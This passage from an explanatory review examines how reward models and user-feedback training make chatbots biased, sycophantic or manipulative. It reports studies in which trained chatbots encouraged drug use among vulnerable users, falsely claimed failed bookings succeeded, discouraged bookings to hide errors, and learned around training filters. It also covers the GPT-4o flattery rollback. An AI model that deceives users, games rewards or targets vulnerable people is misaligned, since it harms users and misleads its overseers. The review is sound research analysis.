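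Reward models can also be less accurate for some dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models could pick the better of two responses to each of 1,843 prompts. They then used a program to rewrite the prompts and responses in African-American English and repeated the test. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points and by as much as 7. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

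In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in standard English, but scored a response that revealed the PIN higher when the request was in African-American English. Training on such scores would teach a chatbot to protect privacy less well when requests are in that dialect.

Mire and colleagues think the shortage of African-American English in preference data may partly explain the lower accuracy. The dialect is also rare in general training text, making up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, according to research described by Haq and Saldías.

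All 17 reward models also scored the standard English responses higher than the rewritten ones, even when the prompt was in African-American English. If a chatbot sometimes replied in the user's dialect, training on these scores would make it do so less often.

The result was much less clear for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their translations into standard English, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African-American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The reward models may therefore have penalised the rewritten responses partly for sounding artificial. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from one of the rewriting methods only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The tweets are also an imperfect test, because they are not answers to a prompt.

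Speakers of African-American English may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suitable for its role than one that used standard English. Lower accuracy is a clearer harm, because nobody benefits from a reward model that is worse at recognising good answers to their questions.

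### Different answers to the same question

Demir and colleagues then trained a chatbot with the biased reward model. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. Next, they trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using Skywork's scores as the reward and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

The training data came from 1,737 pairs of prompts that mentioned different races or genders but called for the same answer, such as cooking instructions for a Black or a white user. The team kept a quarter of the data out of each training run for testing. Three language models judged whether the chatbot's answers had the same substance and tone, assumed the same ability and avoided unnecessary comments about race or gender.

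Training made the chatbot more helpful but lowered its score on all four criteria. It also widened the gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people. But the chatbot's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions fell, so a developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that reinforcement learning had made the chatbot fairer.

The differences can be subtle, as one pair of published answers shows. The team had tried one of its remedies on the chatbot that wrote them, but the remedy worked poorly on open-ended answers. Asked how to reach a savings goal, the chatbot advised a white user to claim an employer's matching pension contributions and consult a financial adviser. Its advice to a Black user mentioned neither and recommended Black-led institutions, mentors and churches. Each answer seems reasonable on its own, so a user would have no reason to complain or withhold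 a thumbs-up.

The study is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a chatbot treat users differently. It does not establish which group receives less useful answers, because the judges assessed only whether demographic details influenced an answer. Agreement between the judges was also only fair after correcting for chance.

The change in bias may look larger than it is because of the starting model. Demir and colleagues describe that model as unbiased but unhelpful, and a model that gives everyone vague answers can hardly treat groups differently. DiscrimEval scores can also rise when a model becomes more confident but no more biased, because they are based on the log-odds of "yes" versus "no". If training doubled all the log-odds, the gap between groups would double too, even if every decision stayed the same.

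The team's most successful remedy changed the reward. Let x and x′ be the two versions of a prompt, y and y′ the chatbot's responses to them, and τ a program that swaps words such as "he" and "she". The remedy penalises

½ ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )².

The first half compares the average reward of two sets of responses to a woman's prompt: those written for her, and those written for a man, with the pronouns changed by the program. The second half does the reverse. Each half scores both sets under the same prompt, so a reward model that scores all men's prompts higher does not distort the comparison.

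This remedy preserved most of the gain in helpfulness and produced the most consistent open-ended answers. Bias still grew, but more slowly. When the training data also included prompts for which race or gender mattered, the DiscrimEval gap grew as much as it did without the remedy.

### When users' reactions are the reward

Another problem with an engagement reward is that large groups of users supply most of the data. Suppose 90% of users are in group A and 10% are in group B. A chatbot uses a chatty style half the time and a plain style the other half. Group A prefers the chatty style 60% of the time, and group B only 30%. Overall, users prefer the chatty style in 57% of comparisons.

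A Bradley-Terry reward model that cannot distinguish the groups would score the chatty style 0.28 higher. With β = 0.1, the best policy would use that style 94% of the time for everyone, neglecting the smaller group B, which usually prefers the plain style. If the reward model instead recognised group B from its dialect, the best policy would stereotype its members, giving them the plain style more than 99.9% of the time although they would prefer the chatty one on 30% of occasions. Engagement might rise in both cases.

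There is little direct evidence of how reinforcement learning for engagement changes demographic bias. *KARMA* trained models on Reddit votes and still found racial bias afterwards, but its bias scores are hard to interpret. Zalouk and Chen used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They trained two small GPT-Neo models with PPO to write answers that would get more votes. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that other researchers had trained on the same data. Sentence completions with male pronouns became less toxic and those with female pronouns became more toxic, and the gap was wider in larger models.

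The researchers attribute the gap to the site's users, most of whom are men. However, they had no comparison model trained on votes from a more balanced group, and the largest model came from a different family. The result justifies measuring toxicity separately for men and women in a larger experiment, but it is too weak to show that the votes caused the gap.

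## Refusals, manipulation and harmful encouragement

Users seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down, so training on their reactions could teach it to comply with requests it should refuse. It could also teach the chatbot to deceive people or encourage dangerous behaviour, if they like the response at the time. Researchers have produced clear cases of both, mostly with simulated users. There is less evidence that engagement rewards weaken refusals.

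### Meta's heart-trained assistant

Han and colleagues at Meta ran the most direct test of refusals. They trained an instruction-following version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on their heart, helpfulness and safety rewards together, using separate prompts for each. The safety reward applied to prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and the heart reward applied to prompts from Meta's users.

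The heart predictor gave low scores to some valid refusals. The team used a small safety classifier to try to remove the examples that caused this, but it barely helped. They left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to keep the chatbot refusing.

They then trained three versions with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts. They used repeated best-of-four selection with a KL penalty, not PPO.

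| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Unsafe responses became slightly more common in both heart-trained versions, but tripling the heart weight did not increase them further. A test would need roughly 4,200 prompts per version to distinguish 11.4% from 12.8% with 95% confidence, and the published rates have no margins of error. The table is therefore weak evidence that the heart reward made the chatbot less safe. It also doesn't show the effect of the heart reward alone, because the safety reward was active in every version. Han and colleagues found that safety and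 heart scores were negatively correlated, so unsafe responses would probably have increased more without the safety reward.

The loss of helpfulness is clearer, since it grew with the heart weight. The team reports losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The differences between scores are more informative. If the scores are on the usual scale, gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 52% and 56% of the time, respectively.

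For the live test, Meta assigned users at random and collected at least a million prompts for each version. The 95% interval for the rise in hearts is about 1% to 19% at the lower weight and 19% to 37% at the higher one. Both intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat prompts as independent, although a few enthusiastic users may have given many of the hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

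The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the number of hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling accurate responses from inaccurate ones, so a response could get a high score for its tone alone.

The heart-trained versions also tended to end conversations. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. After training, the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Repeated goodbyes appeared only at the higher weight, usually when the user's message was unclear. In one published comparison, a user is having a bad day. Both responses invite the user to talk, but the higher-scoring one replaces the closing question, "What's on your mind?", with reassurance and a list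 of support services. This could help someone in crisis, but it could also feel like a dismissal.

The average predicted score rose by 18% and 33% in the two heart-trained versions, and both figures lie within the margins of error of the real increases. Users did give more hearts, as predicted, so this reward hacking came mainly from treating hearts as a measure of quality. A more accurate heart predictor would not have corrected that.

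### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

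Besides the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included better use of memory and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, which can hide a problem. Suppose, for example, that 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering at the start, that they score 0.3 lower than other replies under the original reward, and that each of two changes raises their score by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the best policy would flatter users 0.6% of the time under the original reward and 3.9% of the time with either change alone. With both changes, flattering replies would score 0.1 higher than other replies, and their share would rise to 23.2%.

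This does not establish that the thumbs reward caused the problem. OpenAI's account includes no comparison between versions trained with and without it.

The failure of the tests is better documented. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user, so a chatbot that encouraged a distressed user to do something rash could pass them all.

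OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The A/B test shared a weakness with the new reward, since both depended on users' immediate reactions. If people approve of responses that are bad for them, training on their approval makes such responses more common, and the result then looks like an improvement in the A/B test.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. Other plans included an early testing phase for volunteers and clearer notes on each update's known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

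### Manipulating the users who reward it

Experiments the year before had produced much worse behaviour by training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. In most of the experiments, another copy of the same model played the user and judged the responses.

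The team trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. In each round, the chatbot had thousands of simulated conversations. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team trained the chatbot on both sets, then used the new version to generate the next round of conversations. A few early experiments with a form of rejection fine-tuning gave similar results. The study did not use PPO.

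| Setting | Why a bad response earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wanted support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the desire, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error | Claim success, or put the user off making the booking |
| Advice | The simulated user enjoyed a risky act and rated later responses more highly | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards the act |
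| Politics | The user liked agreement | Agree with extreme views |

In three of the four settings, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely harmless before training. It became harmful within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Few real people would approve of a therapist encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background descriptions implied that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not identify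 these users as gullible.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain this. Suppose that harmful encouragement scores 0.3 higher than good advice with a vulnerable 2% of users and 0.3 lower with everyone else. If the chatbot cannot tell the groups apart, encouragement scores 0.288 lower on average, and training makes it rarer for everybody. If it can, the formula applies to each group's prompts separately. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the odds of harmful encouragement then rise twentyfold for the vulnerable group, whether it makes up 2% of users or 0.2%. The chatbot needs enough examples to learn the difference, but a service with millions of users could easily supply them.

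This kind of harm is also hard to notice in an average. If the chatbot encouraged self-destructive behaviour in every conversation with the vulnerable 2% of users and in no others, the overall rate would be only 2%.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how common such users are. It found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, and above-average rates of thumbs-up for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. One in 300 is well below the 2% that Williams and colleagues tested, and a vulnerable person will not necessarily reward manipulation. The simulation therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to target a small group, but not how often this would happen in a real service.

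Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, because the simulated users went on to have a good experience with whatever harmful act they chose. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not produce much more harm, so the study provides little evidence about manipulation that builds up over weeks.

When asked to reason privately before answering, a trained therapy chatbot occasionally stated a harmful motive, but it usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, even when this meant misreading the situation. In an extreme case, the chatbot was told in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and it concluded that the doctors were wrong. Training had never directly rewarded this reasoning. A monitor that searched a chatbot's reasoning for hostile intentions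 could miss most of these cases. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues found that combining safety training with training on user feedback did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. They took these examples from two public datasets of human preferences about harmful and harmless responses.

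Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores on tests of sycophancy and on RealToxicityPrompts, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on these tests could conclude that the remedy had worked. Even without the safety data, the harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the scores did not differ at all. A toxicity classifier can miss a message that encourages someone to take heroin, because the message can be warm and supportive and contain no rude words.

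The team also had GPT-4o-mini check every conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was consistently best and none eliminated it.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter could detect most of the harmful responses, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. Williams and colleagues traced this to borderline conversations that the filter had let through. If training always favours the slightly more indulgent response, it can push the chatbot past the point at which the filter would flag its responses. In these settings, checking each response before the user sees it should work better than filtering the training data, because the filter would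 then be applied directly to the extreme responses.

In the booking setting, filtering changed the form of the deception. Without the filter, the chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. After filtering, it stopped lying about this and learned to discourage the user from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, so the user never discovered the error and had no reason to complain. This resembles the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues described. The new behaviour is arguably worse for a developer, because a customer will eventually notice a missing ticket but may never realise that the chatbot talked them out of a trip.

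### Competing for an audience

A chatbot can also learn to mislead people when it is trained on an audience's preferences. El and Zou, whose experiments also made election messages more populist, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write product pitches and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou used two training methods, neither of which involves PPO. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on the version the majority chose. The other method, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience would think of the two versions.

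GPT-4o then labelled harmful content in texts on 1,024 new subjects for each task. Each cell gives the rate before training, after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% / 3.97% / 4.79% | 7.78% / 6.64% / 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.60% / 1.69% / 1.86% | 0.98% / 1.24% / 1.37% |
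| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% / 6.97% / 7.23% | 5.08% / 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Misrepresentation in product pitches | 0.91% / 1.43% / 1.27% | 2.28% / 2.41% / 2.60% |

The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the study's abstract is for Qwen after text feedback, and amounts to about 32 more posts out of 1,024. Llama wrote about 23 fewer such posts after the same training, but it started from a much higher rate and still produced more disinformation than Qwen. The simulated audience preferred the trained model's posts to the original's in 57.5% of comparisons for Qwen and 52.4% for Llama, so a gain in engagement does not always bring more disinformation.

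The label "disinformation" also covers fairly small errors. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Inventing a death toll is a fault, but much less serious than promoting a conspiracy theory.

The rise in unsafe encouragement is too small to distinguish from chance. Llama had the largest increase, 39.8%, or about 14 posts instead of 10. GPT-4o missed four of the ten posts that human checkers classed as unsafe encouragement, so the true rates may be higher both before and after training.

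El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. On average, populism and misrepresentation again increased, while disinformation in campaign messages did not change. Unsafe encouragement fell slightly. They conclude that the harms depend on both the audience and the behaviour measured. They did not fine-tune a model on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing.

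In 925 comparisons, real people preferred product descriptions from a Llama model trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time, close to the rate in the simulation. This supports using simulated customers to predict what sells, but no similar test covered the social media posts.

### Can a warmer tone do this by itself?

Meta's heart reward mainly made the chatbot sound more positive. If a warmer style also makes a chatbot less accurate or more likely to agree with users, an engagement reward could cause these problems even if users never reward errors directly.

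Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten responses, without an engagement reward or reinforcement learning.

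The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The size of the increase depended on what the user said.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
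| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 points |

Fine-tuning itself does not seem to cause the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. Asking models to be warm in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

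However, the experiment changed more than tone. The researchers' idea of warmth included validating language, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may start to validate their beliefs too. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten messages against the originals, so they could also have missed some changes in content. The distinction between a warm tone and validation may not matter much to a developer, because the warm responses that users like will often contain both.

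The warm models refused openly harmful requests from the AdvBench collection about as often as the original models did. One likely reason is that the researchers deliberately included refusals in the training data, so the models were trained to refuse in a friendly way. By contrast, Meta's reward model gave valid refusals low scores.

AdvBench also does not test whether a chatbot gives in to emotional pressure. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes a test of 296 harmful requests, each followed by a short appeal to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. Fine-tuning models to be sycophantic substantially weakened their refusals under this pressure. This fine-tuning targeted sycophancy directly, so warmth training may not have the same effect. Still, an unchanged refusal rate on blunt requests is limited evidence that a chatbot would refuse harmful requests from users who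 confide in it.

### Balancing user feedback with other rewards

User feedback has value despite these problems. Users know what they wanted and may later find out whether the answer worked, whereas paid annotators follow written guidelines and judge answers to other people's questions. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgments may not reflect the priorities of everyday users. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong.

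Written feedback can be more informative than a heart. A user who writes that the second step of a calculation is wrong has identified a fault the developer can check, whereas a missing heart could have many explanations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training on users' comments and their long-term conversation history. In its experiments, such comments improved performance on reasoning and other tasks. It also calls for safer reward models and better privacy protection.

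A developer can also use an engagement score to test chatbots without training on it. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. They recommend using the score to block releases that users would dislike, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that the score on its own would mostly measure positive tone.

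When training combines the heart score with other rewards in a weighted sum, a large gain on one reward can outweigh a loss on another. Suppose an unnecessary goodbye raises a response's heart score by 2 and lowers its helpfulness score by 0.5. With a weight of 0.3 on heart and 0.7 on helpfulness, the total rises by 0.25, so training encourages the goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, which would prevent this if the goodbye took helpfulness below the threshold. They left the idea for future work.

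Rewards that come from a model judge instead of users' reactions can encourage sycophancy too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. Some of the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, while others played down the same values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately with users 2.95 percentage points more often, a modest effect. The team had chosen values that were likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

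Information about the user had a larger effect, even without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Generic analytical text with a similar purpose, used as a control, slightly reduced it. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

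Profiles and memory could also help a chatbot single out the users who reward manipulation. Researchers do not seem to have tested this by training a leading 2026 model on real users' reactions. A company could check for it by giving its chatbot the same question with different user histories, some suggesting that the user depends on the chatbot and others suggesting independence. It could then compare the answers from before and after training to see whether the advice to dependent users became more dangerous.

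## Tracing a shift back to the training signal

When a chatbot becomes ruder or more sycophantic during training, its developer needs to know which part of the training caused the change. It could be the engagement reward as a whole, an error in the reward model, a few thousand unusual examples or the choice of prompts. Methods for finding the cause, known as attribution methods, range from comparing whole training runs to estimating the effect of a single example.

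### Training again without the signal

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to repeat the training without it. If B is the rate of some behaviour, such as the share of replies that are hostile, the effect of a signal is

effect = E[ B with the signal ] − E[ B without the signal ],

where each average covers several training runs with different random seeds and nothing else about the training changes.

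Training without the signal can mean giving it no weight in the reward, shuffling its labels so that they carry no information, or deleting particular examples. Han and colleagues used a weight of zero for one version of Meta's assistant, and its responses included farewells least often. This is good evidence that the heart reward caused the farewells, but it doesn't identify the examples that trained the reward model to favour them.

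Deleting examples also makes the training set smaller, so the test needs a control that deletes the same number at random. Suppose the hostile share falls from 5% to 3% after the developer deletes 10,000 suspicious examples, but to 4.5% after deleting 10,000 random ones. Then only 1.5 of the 2 percentage points depend on which examples were deleted. The hostile share also varies by chance between seeds. If its standard deviation is 2 points, the difference between one run with the signal and one without has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a single pair of runs could not detect an effect this small.

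Removing one training signal at a time can fail to reveal the cause of a shift when two signals encourage the same behaviour. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering before training, and that a heart reward and a thumbs-up reward each add 0.5 to the score of a flattering reply. With β = 0.1, the best policy flatters users 94% of the time under either reward alone and 99.96% of the time under both. Removing one reward lowers flattery by less than six points, although the two rewards together raised it by 90. A developer who removed each reward in turn could wrongly conclude that neither had much effect.

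Nobody can retrain a large chatbot 100,000 times to test 100,000 examples, so researchers use methods that need less computation to find likely causes. The value of these methods depends on whether removing the causes they identify also removes the effect.

### Comparing rewarded and unrewarded responses

The easiest method is to examine the labels before any training. If users reward hostile replies more than polite ones, the labels should show it. Li and colleagues found that the chosen responses in Anthropic's preference data were less toxic than the rejected ones, with average toxicity scores of 0.13 and 0.18.

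In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested which features help predict the choices in the same dataset. They gave reward models four numbers alongside the text: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the prompt. They measured how well the models separated chosen from rejected responses, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best model scored 0.74 from the text alone, 0.80 with toxicity added and 0.84 with all four features. Toxicity helped more than any other single feature. The overall gain is surprisingly large, since the numbers mostly describe text the model had already read. Better prediction does not by itself show whether annotators liked or disliked a feature.

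Averages can also hide a feature's importance. Chosen texts in the dataset were on average only about 16 characters longer than rejected ones, out of roughly 950, yet adding length as a feature raised the score from 0.74 to 0.77. Annotators may prefer longer answers to some questions and shorter answers to others.

Feedback from users looks less reassuring than feedback from paid annotators. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to search two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, for messages in which users praised or criticised the chatbot's previous answer. They then used Perspective to score three groups of requests for toxicity: those that had led to praise, those that had led to criticism and a random sample. Each group had 1,000 messages from each collection. In both collections, the requests that led to praise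 were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read these requests, they found that users often praised the chatbot for answering an inappropriate one. Many of the LMSYS examples were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules.

This makes it risky to train a chatbot to imitate every answer that users praise, because the training set would contain more successful jailbreaks than ordinary use does. The finding is weaker evidence about PPO, because PPO compares different answers to the same request, and Perspective scored the users' requests, not the chatbot's answers. Refusals were also rare, at about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were about equally common before praise and criticism. The praise labels are also noisy. On hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly between praise, criticism and no feedback only 55% of the time.

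In a more detailed audit, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in three sets of human preferences. They used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user's claim and to judge whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 test cases. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more strongly than the other response, minus the percentage in which it agreed less strongly.

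| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The team concludes that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, so the data do not support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This is fair for two of the three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap was widest for invalid claims about morality or relationships, and it grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Chatbot Arena is also the only dataset in which people judged answers to their own questions, as users do when they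 leave a heart. The 23.4 figure is imprecise. The team reported categories with more than 100 comparisons, and a category with 100 comparisons, half of them ties, would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points.

A weak preference in the labels can also have a strong effect after training. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 59% of the time, excluding ties, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36 under the Bradley-Terry model. If a reward model learned that gap and nothing offset it, the best policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by about 35. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited these labels without training a model on them, so their audit doesn't measure how much sycophancy the labels cause.

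These audits are also limited to the features researchers think to measure. Some methods produce the list of features automatically. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of preferences into written principles and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) expresses a preference model's inferences in ordinary language so that people can edit them. It cites *What's in my human feedback?* (2025), a method by Movva, Milli and colleagues that learns interpretable descriptions of preference data. Such descriptions could reveal an unexpected habit, such as rewarding farewells, before a chatbot learned it. A developer would still have to remove or relabel the examples and retrain the chatbot to confirm that they caused the habit.

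### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model may learn to favour a feature more strongly than the people who supplied its labels do. To measure this, researchers alter only that feature in a response and see how the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness this way in four open reward models trained on the same data, and in three commercial models acting as judges.

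When a language model adds a feature such as jargon to an answer, it may also make the answer longer or more polished. The team therefore had the model add the feature to each answer, then remove it from the result, and compared the two rewrites. Since the model produced both, any general polish should be present in each.

For each of the five features, the team had 100 pairs of rewrites and asked three people to judge each pair. They calculated two numbers:

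skew = the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher, and

miscalibration = the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of the three people.

A high skew is not always a fault, because people may share the preference. The reward models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. Random choices would disagree on 50%, so the reward models were poor at predicting which sycophantic answers people would like. The commercial judges chose the sycophantic answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Averaged over all five features, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

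The team then looked for the source in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models seem to have learned much stronger preferences from modest patterns in the labels.

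To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had the unwanted feature and added it to the rejected one. They then trained the reward models further on these examples to teach them that the feature does not make an answer better. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. However, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The team attributes both increases to overcorrection, but with 100 pairs per feature, they could also be due to chance.

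This is stronger evidence than a label audit, because the researchers changed the training data and the reward models changed with it. But they added new examples without removing the original imbalance, so the remedy could have worked even if the imbalance was not the cause. They also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with either version. This matters because Hahm and colleagues showed that a trait can spread even when a reward model does not reward it, if better answers tend to have it.

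None of these reward models predicted engagement, but the same test would work on one that did. A developer could add a mild insult to 1,000 replies, remove it again, and compare the predicted chance that the user responds with the insult and after its removal. If the insult raised the prediction, the reward model would be rewarding hostility directly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues traced a change in the reward through to the trained model, using judges whose instructions emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness. All 20 models trained on the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts. If the instructions had made no difference, the chance of all 20 results going in that direction would be about one in a million. The average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps of training to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.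 One would expect this steady growth if training was amplifying a preference in the reward.

The rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.9% with a neutral judge, compared with 39.9% with the emphasised instructions and 36.9% with the others. Replacing the emphasised instructions with neutral ones would therefore lower the rate by about two percentage points. The instructions caused the difference between the models, but most of the sycophancy had another source.

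### The influence of a single example

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. It allows researchers to rank every example without retraining. For a training example z and a test example z′, the influence is

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the loss and the derivatives are with respect to the model's weights. The formula gives the rate at which the test loss changes as z gains weight in training, so a negative value means that z helps the model with z′.

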